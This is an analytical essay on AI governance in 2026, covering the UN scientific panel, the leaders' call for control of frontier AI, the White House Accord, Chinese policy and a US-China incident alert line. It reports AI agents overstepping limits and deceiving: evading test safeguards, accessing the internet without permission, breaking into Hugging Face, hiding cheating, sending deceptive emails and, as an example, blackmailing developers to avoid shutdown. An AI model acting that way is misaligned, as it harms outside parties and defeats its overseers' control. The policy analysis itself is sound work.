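The panel did not choose between the explanations, and both could be true. Critics objected to the emphasis on the second. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), for example, thought it played down the company's responsibility (*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*).

According to a page introducing its brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. It also refused to treat this uncertainty as a sign that AI systems would stay controllable. That is a fair summary of the science, but a government that wants to set a risk threshold needs a number or at least a range.

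The brief makes a strong practical argument for cooperation. AI failures can cross borders, and no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. A shared incident-reporting system would address that problem. The panel reviewed such systems in aviation and other industries as options for governments, but kept to its rule of not making recommendations.

### Two days in Geneva

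The first session of the Global Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum where all 193 UN member states sat together with companies, academics and civil society. Its co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia.

Delegates discussed four subjects: AI's opportunities and implications, the divide between countries, "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", and human rights and human oversight. Frontier risk was not a separate subject and fell mainly under the third, alongside every other safety concern. Secretary-General António Guterres opened the meeting by asking for a global system for governing AI, controls on autonomous weapons, a pledge on child safety, guaranteed access for developing countries, and renewable energy for all AI data centres by 2030.

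Governments can state their views at a meeting of this size, but it is a poor place to negotiate. Three-minute speeches from every member state would have taken more than nine and a half hours. The European Commission's representative, Roberto Viola, asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

Bengio and Ressa presented the panel's report in a plenary session. The session clearly succeeded in giving the scientists wider access, since governments that had never attended a summit on frontier AI heard evidence that reliable methods of control did not exist. Some participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought the report had widened the UN's attention from capacity-building to include safety and security, while others found the talk in Geneva abstract.

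Uptake was much weaker. Governments negotiated no agreement, and the co-chairs left catastrophic risk and loss of control off their list of areas where views were converging. The Global Call's organisers had hoped for a consultation on red lines at this session. Guterres named red lines among his priorities, and civil society groups proposed some, but neither meant that governments were considering a draft.

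In an interview published shortly before the session in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), Ressa said that no country could deal with AI alone and that the UN was the body to do it. "Now the question is, will its Member States move?" she asked. Eleven weeks later, some member states' leaders acted, but outside the Dialogue.

### The leaders' call of September 2026

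Norway and Finland led a joint statement, which their leaders and others published on 21 September, the same day as the panel's brief and as the General Assembly's high-level week began. The statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), refers to AI systems that had recently evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and cites warnings from "leading scientists and executives". The signatories declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and made three demands, addressed to companies, governments and UN member states.

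Several of the demands resemble proposals that scientists and campaigners had made since Paris:

| Earlier proposal | What the leaders asked for |
|---|---|
| Compulsory evaluation of advanced models (Shanghai, 2025) | Companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" |
| Shared reports of AI incidents (Singapore, 2025) | Governments and regional organisations to strengthen shared reporting of serious incidents |
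| An international body for standards and verification (Shanghai, 2025) | UN members to "explore creating" an institution that can do both |
| Thresholds that trigger testing and a delayed release (London, 2026) | The same institution to convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold |
| Agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 (Global Call, 2025) | No prohibition and no deadline |

The leaders' first demand, that companies adopt mandatory testing, is the most specific and the oddest. Testing is mandatory only if someone can punish a company for skipping it, and that is a job for governments. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), an AFP report, described the leaders as urging "binding safety measures". They could have promised to pass such measures at home, but their statement does not.

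Testing before deployment would also come too late for some of the dangers the leaders had in mind. The agents that reached Hugging Face were still being trained and tested, so a rule that applied only when a company was ready to release a model would have missed them. The leaders also asked for safety protocols more generally, and a good protocol could cover internal use, but the campaigners who responded that week were right to ask for that coverage explicitly.

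The leaders used their second demand to try to reconcile the two agendas that had divided the UN's consultations. They asked governments to coordinate standards and to give every region access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. Building this capacity directly supports safety, because a country that can test a model no longer has to rely on a foreign developer's claims about it.

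The third demand, for an institution that sets standards and enables verification, comes closest to what the Shanghai group wanted and goes much further than any summit text had. However, the leaders asked UN members only to "explore" such an institution. The statement does not define the thresholds and calls only for a meeting if they are crossed, whereas the London proposal would require developers to delay a model's release.

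The call describes the dangers less fully than the Seoul ministers' statement of 2024, omitting chemical and biological weapons, deception, and models that copy themselves. It goes further on remedies, adding independent evaluators with sufficient access, shared incident reports and a possible verification body.

#### Who signed and who did not

The statement had 22 first signatories. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, counted them as 22 countries, but Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. The leaders therefore represented 20 countries and the Commission:

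- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain
- **Asia and the Middle East:** Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
- **Africa:** Kenya and South Africa
- **Elsewhere:** Australia and Canada

The range of countries suggests that rich Western governments are not alone in worrying about control of AI. The presidents of Kenya and South Africa also wanted wider access to AI, and by signing the text they could ask for both control and access.

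The first signatories did not include the United States or China, where companies develop almost all the leading models. They also did not include Britain, South Korea, France or India, which had hosted the four AI summits, or Switzerland, the next host. The United Arab Emirates, which will host in 2028, did sign.

The missing signatures do not prove that these governments opposed the demands. According to Aguirre, President Emmanuel Macron of France pressed for stronger controls the next day. But the governments had chaired the negotiations since Bletchley, and their support would have made it easier to get the demands into a later summit text.

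The statement remained open to other leaders. The published text lists only the first 22, but by 24 September the campaigners at AI Safety Connect cited more than 27 heads of state and government, which suggests that several joined within three days. Far more countries, 90 in all, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which was much less demanding.

Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' appeals but thought them insufficient. He wanted every country to license AI systems before development and release, make companies and executives liable for harm, halt the most dangerous work, and bar from its market any company that failed basic safety requirements. The signatories could take the last step without American or Chinese consent, but it would hurt their own businesses and public services, which use the models they would be excluding.

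### Appeals from UN officials

The leaders' statement left out international red lines on what advanced AI must never be permitted to do. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had asked governments for them two weeks earlier, in a speech to the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 7 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). He warned that advanced AI could pose an existential risk and said that everyone acknowledged the need for AI governance, "but where is the action?"

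Türk also suggested where such red lines might begin. He said that AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off, "is AI that is too powerful". Both examples concern loss of control, which many human rights researchers had regarded as a distraction from existing harms. Türk also made a complaint that those researchers shared, that "a handful of men" held almost unlimited power over AI. His support for red lines shows that the two concerns are compatible, although he did not draft a rule or say who would enforce it.

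He addressed his appeal to the countries that host AI development and those in its supply chains, a much smaller group than the UN's membership. This is a promising choice. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found several steps in the supply chain where a single company held at least 80% of the world market, such as ASML in the most advanced chip-making machines. ASML is Dutch, and the Dutch prime minister signed the leaders' call. A few governments could therefore put pressure on developers in other countries, if they were willing to accept the commercial and diplomatic consequences.

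Guterres had spoken on the subject throughout the year, and in his farewell address to world leaders on 22 September he called for the "responsible pacing" of AI. The next day the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council, where Bengio had raised the Global Call a year earlier. Scientists wanted governments to restrain these companies' products, but the companies now had access to the Council too.

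Speaking in Barbados on 23 November at the close of a Special Summit on AI Safety, Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He said the framework would need credible, independent oversight, and he wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) adds that countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

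The Barbados summit produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Despite its title, the main request Xinhua reports from it is for more investment in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give each country access to a basic level of computing power. They also wanted stronger institutions for managing AI risks, and Prime Minister Mia Mottley said they had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. She was probably referring to the leaders' call from September.

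The day after his Barbados speech, Guterres told the Security Council what the framework might require. He said governments should agree on common baselines for frontier systems, common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, and the safeguards needed to address those risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, where people came to trust the technology because society held its makers to account.

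This proposal follows the order that the Singapore organisers recommended, with shared measurement first and then rules based on it. It would also suit governments that dislike prohibitions, because a baseline can start modest and become stricter later. But "framework" could mean almost anything, from a verification agency to another voluntary code. Guterres asked for a result by a certain date, but the reports of his speeches mention no draft text and no process for negotiating one.

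### The outcome of the end-2026 deadline

In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the Global Call's deadline, governments had no international agreement on red lines for frontier AI. In late November, Guterres was still urging them to work "toward" a general framework and giving them until late 2027.

Governments also did not take the smaller steps that the campaign's organisers had suggested for 2026. They endorsed no initial red lines in New Delhi and held no consultation on them in Geneva. In early December there was no sign of a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or of a group of ministers ready to begin them.

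The missed deadline alone is weak evidence against the idea of red lines, because fifteen months is very little time to agree on a treaty. States have discussed autonomous weapons for far longer, and Guterres was still asking on 24 November for negotiations to begin. The failure to begin talks on frontier AI is stronger evidence, because opening a negotiation commits a government to very little.

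Official support for the scientists' proposals consisted mostly of statements. Heads of government endorsed independent evaluation and a possible verification body, and senior UN officials endorsed red lines and common baselines, but these endorsements placed no duty on any developer. Governments had set up the panel and the Dialogue, whose members can assess and discuss but cannot inspect a company or stop a model. Some jurisdictions had legally binding prohibitions, such as the EU's ban on social scoring, but that ban predated the Global Call and did not address loss of control.

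The UN's rules make the next step difficult. The General Assembly can pass a resolution on AI without the United States or China, but it cannot require states to restrain their companies. The Security Council can bind all members when it finds a threat to peace, and the panel suggested in its September brief that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. But the United States and China can each veto the Council's decisions. A treaty would bind only the countries that joined it.

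Guterres's new deadline is in November 2027, almost a year after he leaves office. Before then, governments will meet in May for the Dialogue's second session, the last that the General Assembly has approved, and in June for the Geneva summit. They are also due to review the Global Digital Compact in May.

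## Whether the countries and companies building frontier AI accepted limits

Any framework that the UN agrees on by late 2027 will restrain frontier AI only if it applies to companies in the United States and China, which develop almost all the leading models. Neither government was among the first signatories of the leaders' call in September 2026, but each had its own policy. Eight days after the call, six American companies signed an accord with President Trump. Any of these measures counts as a limit only if it names something a developer may not do or a point at which it must stop, and if someone outside the company can find out about violations.

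### American policy up to the June order

On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to impose "centralized control and global governance" on AI. He was in a small minority. Klare (2025) reports in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* that many other speakers, including South Korea's president and Britain's deputy prime minister, wanted formal controls on military AI.

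Kratsios's objection to international bodies left room for deals between governments and for voluntary rules at home, and the administration tried both in 2026. It also had a commercial interest in AI exports, which international limits on frontier models would restrict. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents the rejection of global governance as part of a search for "real AI sovereignty", in which allies build national AI systems with American technology.

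The administration was willing to sign multilateral texts that suited this policy. In September 2026 it hosted a G20 meeting in North Carolina, where every member, including China, backed non-binding principles that favoured light regulation. The G20's *AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), dated the same week, opens with AI's promise "to power a new era of industry".

Trump's main domestic measure on frontier models was an executive order of 2 June 2026. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, but the White House scrapped it in May after weeks of internal conflict, according to The Next Web. The text that Trump signed, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary process:

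1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have reached it.
3. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together.

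The partners would use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Scientists at the IDAIS meeting in London had made a similar proposal six weeks earlier, asking developers to let defenders use a model first. But the scientists had wanted a legal compact, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or permits.

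The order therefore contains half of a risk threshold, because it provides for a measurable level of capability but requires no action when a model reaches it. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that deceived its testers or helped people make a pathogen would fall outside it unless it was also good at hacking. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not explain what officials should do with a model during the 30 days, beyond deciding whether it is covered.

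#### A rulebook that only the companies have seen

Officials showed the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on 4 August, and the companies agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with the briefing, quoted or summarised in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The framework reportedly covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that present national security risks, but officials had not clearly defined either condition.

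It appears to exclude models that anyone can download, a particular worry for the scientists in Singapore and London. Leaving them out may help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, but it also exempts the Chinese releases that worry Washington.

The strictest reported provision would require companies to hold the model in a high-security environment during the review and restrict their own employees' access to it. Most proposals for testing before release don't cover how a company uses a model internally, so even a 30-day restriction would be new. However, it would apply only to companies that chose to submit a model.

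The secrecy drew complaints from people who rarely agree. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants stronger federal rules, wrote that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, objected to a "de facto licensing regime" that officials were devising behind closed doors. Representative Lori Trahan had co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would move oversight to a civilian agency. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of advocates, asked the president on 9 September to publish the framework.

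One argument for keeping the benchmark secret is that developers could otherwise train their models to score just below the threshold, but that argument does not apply to the list of duties. A secret threshold also cannot reassure a rival, because Chinese officials cannot tell whether an American model has crossed it or what happened next.

The government also has more power than the order's voluntary wording suggests. That same month the Department of Commerce made Anthropic withdraw two models worldwide for 18 days, which shows that officials could stop a release. There was no published standard that another company could have used to predict the decision.

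Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. According to Tanner and colleagues, it directs agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A developer could lose federal business for keeping its own red line on autonomous weapons, for example.

### The White House Accord

By September the administration needed to respond to a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside systems. On the 29th Trump had lunch with technology executives and then released the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name follows an order he signed the same day directing federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. Microsoft did not sign, although it had agreed in May to let the government test its models.

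*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the accord's four layers of control. The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met officials and agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives those dates.

| Layer | What each company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a timetable by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
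| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| Board committee | Receive the reports and make sure that problems are fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord is better than the leaders' call in one respect, because it explicitly covers training as well as deployment. It also asks companies to monitor alignment, which was not among the examples of "demonstrable risks" that the administration gave its testing institute, CAISI, a year earlier.

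But no layer includes a point at which a company must stop. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls work as the company itself intended, whereas an accountant checks a company's books against rules that somebody else wrote. The AI companies must also hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. If those standards are undemanding, a company with a dangerous model could pass a correctly conducted audit.

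The auditor reports to the board committee. Five days before the signing, the campaigners at AI Safety Connect had asked for auditors who could choose their own tests and publish the results. The companies accepted the word "independent" and the principle of an outside check, but did not commit to letting the auditor choose its tests or publish its results.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The text mentions that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads the accord as the point when self-regulation became Washington's formal response. If a company broke its promises,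 the Federal Trade Commission might conceivably bring a case against it for deceiving consumers, but the commission had that power before the accord.

#### A task force, and a president who changed his emphasis

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to oversee AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, lead it, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The force acted before it had a charter. A State Department spokesman told Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, that the force took its first "action" because an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. By mid-October the force had told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence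 Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

That warning is firmer than anything in the accord, but it would matter more if officials had named a penalty. Neither the accord nor the June order provides one. Trump had also talked about a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*.

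It is hard to infer a policy from President Trump's remarks that autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but said in the same speech that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

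The November remarks are consistent if "guardrails" means promises that companies make and check themselves. On that reading, Trump had accepted that the risks were real enough to need managing, which he had denied in September, but had not changed his mind about who should manage them.

### What China proposed and what it required

Chinese leaders spoke in favour of the international rules that Washington rejected. On 26 July 2025, the day after the scientists' meeting in Shanghai ended, the World AI Conference opened there and released a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) lists safety measures in the plan, many of which would have fitted in the Singapore Consensus. They include shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise, a global framework for sharing threat information, emergency response, and more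 research on interpretability, which means understanding how a model works internally.

Concordia AI doubted that the plan would have much practical effect. The conference issued it, not the central government directly, and it named no agency to carry it out. The plan placed no duty on any Chinese company, but China's foreign ministry published the text, so it can fairly be read as a statement of diplomatic position.

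President Xi Jinping opened the 2026 conference on 17 July by saying that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI wants a halt to superintelligence and collected the quotations to show that China would cooperate, so it selected the most encouraging remarks. Even so, Xi named more measures than Premier Li Qiang had in 2025, when the official summary of Li's speech said that humans should always control AI.

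#### The chair's statement and the new organisation

The conference ended with a statement of 15 points, published in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). A chair's statement gives the host's account of a meeting, and delegations do not sign it. The first six points deal with innovation, adoption, open-source software, data, energy and jobs. Security comes next, and four points on it are more detailed than anything in the New Delhi declaration:

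- **Human control:** governments should develop laws, monitoring and emergency systems, and ensure that AI "always remains under human control".
- **Frontier models:** "global leading AI enterprises" should conduct research prudently, equip their models with guardrails and deploy them safely, because the models could threaten finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport.
- **Agents:** they need clear limits on what they may decide, and a way for people to trace what they have done.
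- **Criminals and terrorists:** countries should fight misuse together and set up crisis management on a global scale.

The point about agents resembles several principles in the Singapore companion report, published the same month. The point about frontier models is less even-handed than it sounds, since most of the "global leading" companies are American. None of the points mentions thresholds, outside evaluators or when a company should withhold a model.

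At the same conference, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. The agreement is a treaty and so binding in form, which makes it the most formal of China's initiatives. But the organisation's purpose is to help countries of the Global South develop, use and govern AI, and its principles include respect for national sovereignty. Nothing in the description gives it power to inspect developers or set standards they must meet, and its commitment to sovereignty would make such powers awkward to seek. Apart from China, the countries that build most frontier AI have not joined.

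#### Rules at home

Chinese law lets regulators prevent the launch of some AI services, a power that American federal law does not provide. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which the country's internet regulator and six other agencies issued in 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that can influence opinion. The agencies wrote the measures largely to address content, including political content. The measures also exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover a dangerous agent in internal testing.

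China's revised cybersecurity law, in force since January 2026, adds a general commitment to monitor and assess AI risks, which matches part of what Xi asked for. Neither law sets a capability threshold for frontier models, so both fall short of what he said about loss of control.

For frontier risk in particular, China relied on voluntary commitments, as the United States did. In July 2025, five companies joined 17 others in commitments promoted by a research academy under the industry ministry. The signatories promise to have safety teams, test their models and be open about them, which is similar to the first two layers of the White House Accord. An earlier version mentioned research on the safety of agents, while the revised version refers to "frontier fields" without specifying the risks. Concordia AI found the companies' published practices too generic to show what any of them did.

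The most specific Chinese thresholds come from a framework published in 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institution, and Concordia AI. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and deception. Researchers then tested 18 models against it. Developers may use the framework as a guideline but are not required to.

#### Reading the motives

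Tanner and colleagues see the new organisation as reflecting an ambition to build an alternative institutional structure, with China as the champion of multilateral cooperation. Xi promoted the idea at the 2025 Asia-Pacific leaders' summit, when the United States skipped the leaders' part of the meeting. MIRI takes the same speeches as a sign that China wants to coordinate on the danger itself. Both readings can be right, since a government may fear losing control of AI and also value leading an organisation its rival has declined to join.

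Speeches don't show which motive is at work, because either would lead to the same speeches. China also has little to lose by asking leading companies to be prudent while it has far less computing power than the United States. Decisions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. The clearest test would be how China handles downloadable models, which have won Chinese companies users abroad. The London scientists particularly wanted to delay the release of any that had dangerous abilities. The chair's statement calls open source a "vital" path to inclusive development and asks countries to encourage it "in a responsible manner", but does not mention delaying a release.

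### What staff signed and what their employers promised

Some senior employees of the American companies had asked for much stronger limits than their employers accepted. Senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had backed the Global Call's proposal that governments agree on prohibitions and enforce them. In July 2026 more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders signed "Pacing the Frontier", which made a request related to the Rome participants' appeal for a coordinated slowdown. Their employers' accord two months later included no prohibitions or slowdown and gave governments no power to enforce its terms.

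The difference arises because an employee can sign without harming the company's business, while a company that stops alone may lose customers to one that continues. This is why the staff had asked for rules or coordination that would apply to everyone. Their signatures therefore don't show what their employers would do under a common rule. Amodei had argued for slowing frontier development, but he still signed an accord that did not slow it.

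The Chinese company Z.ai is a partial exception. It signed the Global Call as an organisation, so its support for red lines is a company position rather than the view of individual employees. Under its former name, Zhipu, it had also joined the Seoul commitments. However, the Call named no particular red lines, and signing it did not commit Z.ai to withholding anything.

The accord is weaker on limits than the promises companies made in Seoul in 2024, but stronger on checking. In Seoul, companies promised to hold back a model that was too risky. That was a real limit, even though each company set its own threshold and no auditor examined it. The accord adds an auditor but does not repeat the promise. A serious audit would combine the two by checking whether a company had followed the framework it published after Seoul, and nothing in the accord prevents a company from requesting one.

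The value of the internal layers depends on whether executives listen. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, OpenAI already had people who noticed the danger, but it needed someone who could overrule the executives. The board committee is the only layer of the accord that might do that.

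### Who can check

CAISI had testing agreements with five developers by May 2026. NIST (2026) explained that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so its staff can see abilities that the filters normally hide. The staff can also work in classified settings. The agreements are meant to produce "voluntary product improvements", so a developer can still release a model after a worrying result.

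In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI models it had tested, and attributed 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models had invented identities on the software site GitHub and sent deceptive emails to real people. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off some safeguards, so the results are weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use. But because an outside tester published the results, customers and other governments can question both companies about them.

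Outside testers can also make mistakes. Nolan reports that a Meta model broke into another company's systems that summer after Irregular, a firm running the evaluation, misconfigured the test. The accord's auditors will need to be competent as well as independent, and the six companies had less than a month to find them after agreeing on the dates.

Most of the binding limits came from American states and the EU. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois passed the first state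 law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can fine those that don't. In 2026 the EU postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, but those duties mainly concern uses such as hiring. All these laws give outsiders more to check than the White House Accord does, but they mostly regulate disclosure and procedure, and under the California law the developer writes the framework it must follow. The state laws may not last, since a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some state rules on AI, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

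### An alert line between Washington and Beijing

The United States would not discuss limits on AI at the UN, but in September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington was open to talking about "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). Trump and Xi met at the White House the following week. They signed no formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but the two sides agreed to set up a system for alerting each other to incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

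On 10 November, a week before the leaders were due to meet again in Shenzhen, Bessent said the next step would be a new dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and a direct channel would carry warnings of serious incidents. The plan puts frontier risk on the agenda of the only two governments that could jointly limit most of the industry, but it does not limit what either country may build.

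By 17 November, the U.S. and Chinese governments had agreed to create the channel, but public statements had not explained who would staff it, which incidents would trigger an alert or what would happen after one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel will be of little help until officials know when to use it.

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear accidents. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that could detonate a nuclear weapon. Both sides knew what a detonation was, but it is less obvious what counts as an AI incident. If an agent escaped from a Chinese company's test and began copying itself onto American servers, both governments would want a warning. If a model had only deceived its testers in a closed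 laboratory, a warning would reveal a weakness, and perhaps the model's abilities, to a competitor, and a government might decide that the incident was not serious.

Governments can also pass on only what they know, so the channel depends on companies reporting incidents to their own governments. The American task force had demanded such reports only since October, with no stated penalty for failing to file them. Some US state laws and the EU's AI Act impose firmer reporting duties, but those reports go to other authorities.

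Scientists and policy researchers had worked on this kind of arrangement before the two governments announced it. During the Shanghai conference of July 2025, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, and institutes at Oxford and Tsinghua held a private workshop called "Early Warning and Crisis Coordination for Advanced AI". On the main stage, Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive, recommended regular talks between the two countries on specific topics. In April 2026 the IDAIS participants in London asked the leading AI countries to share information about threats. The official plan came later and resembles these proposals, but that does not show that officials took the idea from the scientists. The escapes of AI agents over the summer also gave officials an obvious reason to want an alert line.

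The exchange of testing methods gives scientists a more direct role, because diplomats cannot carry it out alone. The natural Chinese partner is the China AI Safety and Development Association, whose leaders include Xue Lan and Andrew Yao, both of whom signed the Shanghai statement. The natural American partner is CAISI, but no American federal agency was listed as a contributor to either edition of the Singapore Consensus. If the exchange goes ahead, the Chinese delegation could include people who have discussed these tests with foreign colleagues for years, while the Americans would depend on officials who had mostly stayed away from those discussions.

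## Whether scientists or incidents changed governments' positions

It is uncertain whether scientists helped bring about the alert line between Washington and Beijing, or much else that governments did in 2026. Scientists had asked for outside testing, shared incident reports and an international body, and in September heads of government asked for something similar. But governments may have acted because AI systems had done alarming things and the people building them had issued warnings. If so, governments would have done just as much if scientists had never met in Singapore or Shanghai.

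### The breach and the developers' letter

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The agents got around the test's safeguards, accessed the internet without permission and hid their attempts to cheat, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). In the period the UN panel examined, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a software tool not designed for communication between agents. Their activity also reached one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

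On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had contained an attack "by an autonomous AI agent" and had reported it to law enforcement. It did not yet know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said he believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Governments have fewer established ways of dealing with an attack that no person ordered than with a criminal who breaks into a company's computers.

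On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the companies "could be close to automating AI research" and that capabilities might then grow faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace that research. The signatories wanted these tools in case a slowdown became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they did not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

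A copy of the list from the first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic had the most, with 533, followed by OpenAI with 330, Google with 191 and Meta with 62. The total passed 1,300 within a week. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The signatories were still a small part of the workforce, about 10% of staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google, according to an estimate based on LinkedIn figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

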